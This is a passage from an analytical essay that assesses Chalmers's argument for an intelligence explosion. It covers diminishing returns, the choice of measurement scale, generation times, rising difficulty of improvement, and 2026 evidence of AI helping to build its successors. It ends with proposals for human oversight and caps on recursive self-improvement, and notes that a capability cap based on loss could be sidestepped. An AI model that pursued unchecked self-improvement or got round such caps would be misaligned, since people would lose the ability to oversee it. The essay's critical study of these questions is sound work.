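The thesis could fail if each gain leads to a smaller one. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with steady gains of 10%, and with gains that shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, then a quarter of the first. In each case, intelligence starts at 1.

| Generations | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … |
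|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

Steady gains multiply intelligence a hundredfold in 49 generations. Gains that halve each time never raise it past about 1.21 times its starting level. The gains in the last column would raise it without limit, but they would take about 6 × 10^19 generations to reach a hundredfold increase. An argument that intelligence can rise forever therefore doesn't establish that it will rise far.

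One of Drew McDermott's objections in 2012 was that the steps might shrink. A series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, approaches a limit, so endless improvement doesn't guarantee superintelligence. Chalmers replies that his definitions already require every step to be at least δ. They do, but if gains shrink this way, at some point no machine can build a successor that is δ better, and the series ends. McDermott's example doesn't refute the induction, but it casts doubt on the premise that there is always a next machine.

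Chalmers agrees that the proportionality thesis is the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on it. He argues for the thesis only briefly, saying he expects a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important.

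Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, and if they couldn't, the gain could not carry over to another generation. These objections seem right, and they remove the main support for the thesis, though they don't show that it is false.

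Chalmers also constructs a parody of the argument, prompted by a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley who remarked that what applies to designing machines may also apply to teaching people. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we can produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, because the brain's limited capacity probably brings diminishing returns.

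The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion, so Good's argument needs more than its form to be persuasive. A defender has to point to a relevant difference between teaching and engineering. The obvious one is that a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain, whereas an engineer can give a machine more memory and computing power. But an intelligence explosion would then depend on a growing supply of computing power.

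If intelligence does level off, faster thinking might still produce much of the expected gain in capability. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and puts it many levels above us. But the real project also had to build reactors and separate uranium, and faster thinking would not have cut that work to a second.

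### How the result depends on the measure

Whether gains in intelligence are steady or shrinking depends on the scale used to measure them as well as on the machines. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Suppose people score 100 and each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last. If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, people score 2 and each generation adds about 0.041. That is a gain of 2.1% for the first machine but only 1.0% for the forty-ninth, which scores about 4.03. The forty-ninth machine is 107 times as intelligent as people on the original scale and twice as intelligent on the new one, although the machines and their order are the same.

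Chalmers deals with this by treating δ as a ratio. He also requires AI++ to have a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, and accepts only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. This fixes the logic, but the argument now needs a ratio scale, which nobody has found for intelligence. Intuition is little help, because most people can tell that Einstein was smarter than a toddler but not whether he was three or thirty times as smart.

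The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the problem with the Elo ratings of chess players. A rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in strength, and it is unclear which description is better.

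This weakens one of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential gains. The odds of winning are one for chess and Go, but they don't apply to weather prediction. Thorstad could also still ask why a machine with ten times the odds of winning at chess should be ten times better at designing machines.

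In some models of an explosion, capability passes every finite level before a fixed date, which Ord calls singular growth. This claim is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without bound by some date, so does its logarithm. Switching from one to the other can change whether growth is exponential but not whether it is singular. The choice does matter when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a measure of roughly this kind. An infinite horizon would mean perfect performance on one class of computer task, and the machine could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work.

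### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Chalmers has a second version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It uses two capacities:

- G is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- H is something we care about, such as scientific ability, and a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

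Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a machine with a G of 110. That machine's G is 1.1 times ours, so the best G it can create is at least 1.1 times the best we can create. This comes to at least 121, and the machine after that can reach 133. As these steps continue, G explodes and H rises with it.

H may rise much more slowly than G. If H gains one point whenever G grows tenfold, H will eventually pass every level, but a hundredfold rise in G adds only two points. Chalmers also allows for a less direct link between the two. For example, skill at designing machines may have little to do with being happy, but it may well go along with skill at designing happy machines.

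The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard an early version of this argument in 2009 and objected on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that G was unspecified. He also thought the talk of defeaters reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". In his 2010 article, Chalmers answers the second complaint by restricting what counts as a defeater, but he grants that the boundary is blurred. For example, a shortage of computer chips could either keep a machine from using its ability to build a successor or mean that it never had the ability.

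The article answers the complaint about G only in part. It defines G by what G does, and suggests programming ability as a candidate. Any capacity that fits the definition will explode, but the definition gives no reason to think that such a capacity exists. Pigliucci's objection therefore leaves the argument with only a conditional conclusion, that if some capacity amplifies itself, it will explode. Someone still has to find that capacity and measure it.

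The problem of scale returns when we measure G. On a logarithmic scale, the first machine's G is 2.07% above ours, but the G of the best machine it can create is only 2.03% above that of the best machine we can create. G is then no longer self-amplifying, although the machines are the same. So even if the argument avoids the word "intelligence", it still needs a capacity with meaningful ratios. Programming ability might be such a capacity if we measured it by something like the time a task takes.

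The link between G and H is a separate weak point. AI benchmark scores share a common factor, which would support the link if improving one skill raised the others. But the scores would look much the same if developers had improved each skill separately. In that case, programming ability could explode while other abilities lagged, unless the machines also worked on those.

### A chain without a single scale

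Even if the critics are right that minds have no total order, the argument can still hold if each machine dominates the one that designed it on some agreed list of abilities that includes design.

Such a chain can stop even when a single score would keep rising. Suppose a machine scores 90 and 40 on two abilities, and it has two best designs for a successor, one scoring 120 and 35 and the other 85 and 80. Most people would call either design progress, but each scores lower than the original on one ability, so neither dominates it and the chain stops.

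Chalmers argues that gradual improvement is unlikely to get stuck, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and there are many paths upwards. That is a good argument if there is one score to improve, but if each step must achieve dominance, the risk of getting stuck grows with the number of abilities. If a random change to a design is equally likely to help or harm each ability, independently of the others, half of such changes help a given ability, but only one in 1,024 helps ten abilities at once.

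With more computing power, the machine could build both successors and send each task to the one that is better at it. The pair would have scores of 120 and 80, which dominates the original. This works as long as something can tell which successor to use and there are resources to run both. The lack of a total order therefore weakens the argument less than critics sometimes suggest, but the argument still depends on resources continuing to grow or on designers avoiding trade-offs for many generations in a row.

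### Designing and testing a successor

If ingenuity needs new problems, an intelligence explosion would supply them. Once a machine has used every method it knows in building its successor, finding a further improvement is by definition a new problem. The successor then has a different design to improve, with weaknesses nobody has studied.

A designer of intelligent machines also needs to find out whether its ideas work. R-Zero, the system that wrote its own mathematics questions, got worse after three rounds because it had no reliable way to check them. A designer that can't reliably test its machines could go wrong in the same way, and a reliable test may require training a large model and trying it on long tasks.

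Ord argues that the time taken to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time, matters more than the size of each gain. In an example from Ray Solomonoff, machines do the research that doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many generations can happen before any given date, so no finite gain per generation, however large, can make growth singular. Shrinking generation times don't guarantee singular growth either, because generations that last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an infinite time.

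Suppose that each design improves on the last by 10%, that the first successor takes 12 months to design and each later one takes half as long as the one before, and that every design needs a three-month test. The design work would never total more than two years, but with testing, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain would take just over 14 years. Design time soon becomes negligible, so growth settles at 10% every three months, or about 46% a year.

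That growth is still very fast and could continue for a long time. Ord considers it plausible that growth will speed up while machines take over the work, settle into a faster exponential when the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. He thinks singular growth is harder to achieve than earlier models implied. He also stresses that a simple tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even without an explosion.

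### If each improvement is harder than the last

Machines that become better designers may also face harder design problems. Thorstad thinks this applies to anyone who looks for ideas, and that machines can't escape it by being cleverer or remembering more. His main evidence is that human research productivity has fallen. He adds that a single bottleneck, such as waiting for experiments to finish, is enough to slow the process.

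In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that if effort and difficulty both rise in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out and growth is linear, so in his view there is no explosion. Other assumptions give very different results. In the table, effort is proportional to intelligence, which starts at 1 and initially grows 100% a year.

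| How difficulty changes as intelligence rises | Kind of growth | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halves when intelligence doubles | singular | 0.99 |
| Stays the same | exponential | 4.6 |
| Rises with its square root | quadratic | 18 |
| Rises in proportion | linear | 99 |
| Rises with its square | slower and slower | 5,000 |

Intelligence has no upper limit in any of these cases. Rising difficulty slows its growth, but an upper limit would need some other cause. Slow growth still matters to the argument because Chalmers's conclusion includes a time limit, which a hundredfold gain over 5,000 years would not meet.

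Benthall also looks for limits, focusing on prediction, which he takes to be an ability that any intelligent system needs. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence might improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. Better starting assumptions would help, but it can't choose them intelligently, because whatever it has learned counts as evidence. It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world. He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very much by rewriting its own code.

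These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't show that current systems are near them. A program whose calculations are a poor approximation of the ideal could improve a great deal before reaching it. His claim that data is important has some support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. But the data improved partly because people had found better ways to extract and filter text, and a machine could do that work without collecting anything new.

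### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

AI companies now use their models to develop new ones, so it is possible to check whether the process has begun. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

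The following month, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the recent models and the pace of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim that the process runs on its own.

Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, the company might need AI's help just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The pace of release is also weak evidence. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, but they differ in how they balance speed against depth, so they are not successive generations that each helped design the next.

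OpenAI's figures show a clearer change. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece had been rising by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

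This is what we would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March in similar terms.

A rough calculation suggests that delayed research doesn't explain all of the change. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, while two years at the old rate would have lowered it by only 0.044. Some of the rest could come from the delayed use of more computing power, or from faster progress in the years before the stall, which wouldn't show in a single line through all the data from 2022 to 2025. If the change was a one-off, the rate should fall back once OpenAI has caught up, but nine months of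 data are too few to tell.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a central measure of the intelligence of leading models. Loss is attractive as a scale because it is a single, clearly defined number. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't imply a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows.

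Capability indexes also have bends, where the rate of improvement changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people credit the later change to coding agents, programs that write and test software. Nobody explained the earlier change that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The two companies may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If each advance in AI research were speeding up the next, one would expect a company to speed up repeatedly, but so far each has done so only once.

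Even the shape of the change is uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump when the Mythos model appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index based on WeirdML, although other measures showed one. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on working under those limits. The gains may have been in the skills that developers were training, as the contingent view of AI progress would predict.

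None of these trends can confirm or refute the proportionality thesis, because the thesis is about how much each generation adds to the ability to design the next, and a graph of capability over time also reflects changes in money, computing power and human effort. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for infinity, since that depends on what happens at every later level. As a caution, Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

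Holding the other factors fixed would give better evidence. A company could give successive models the same computing budget and deadline, ask each to improve the same small model, and compare the results. It could also publish its generation times. If each model produced a larger gain than the last in less time, that would support the thesis over the range tested, while shrinking gains would count against it.

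In 2010 Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation: people or machines might choose not to build the next system. AI companies are now discussing something close to this. Kaplan describes a proposal from Pachocki that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan himself writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Oversight also sets a minimum time between generations. If people took a month to review each new machine, there could be at most 12 generations a year, and a steady gain of 10% per generation would multiply capability by about three over the year.

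Such limits also depend on the choice of measure. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. A model could then become much more capable while its loss stayed below the agreed limit.
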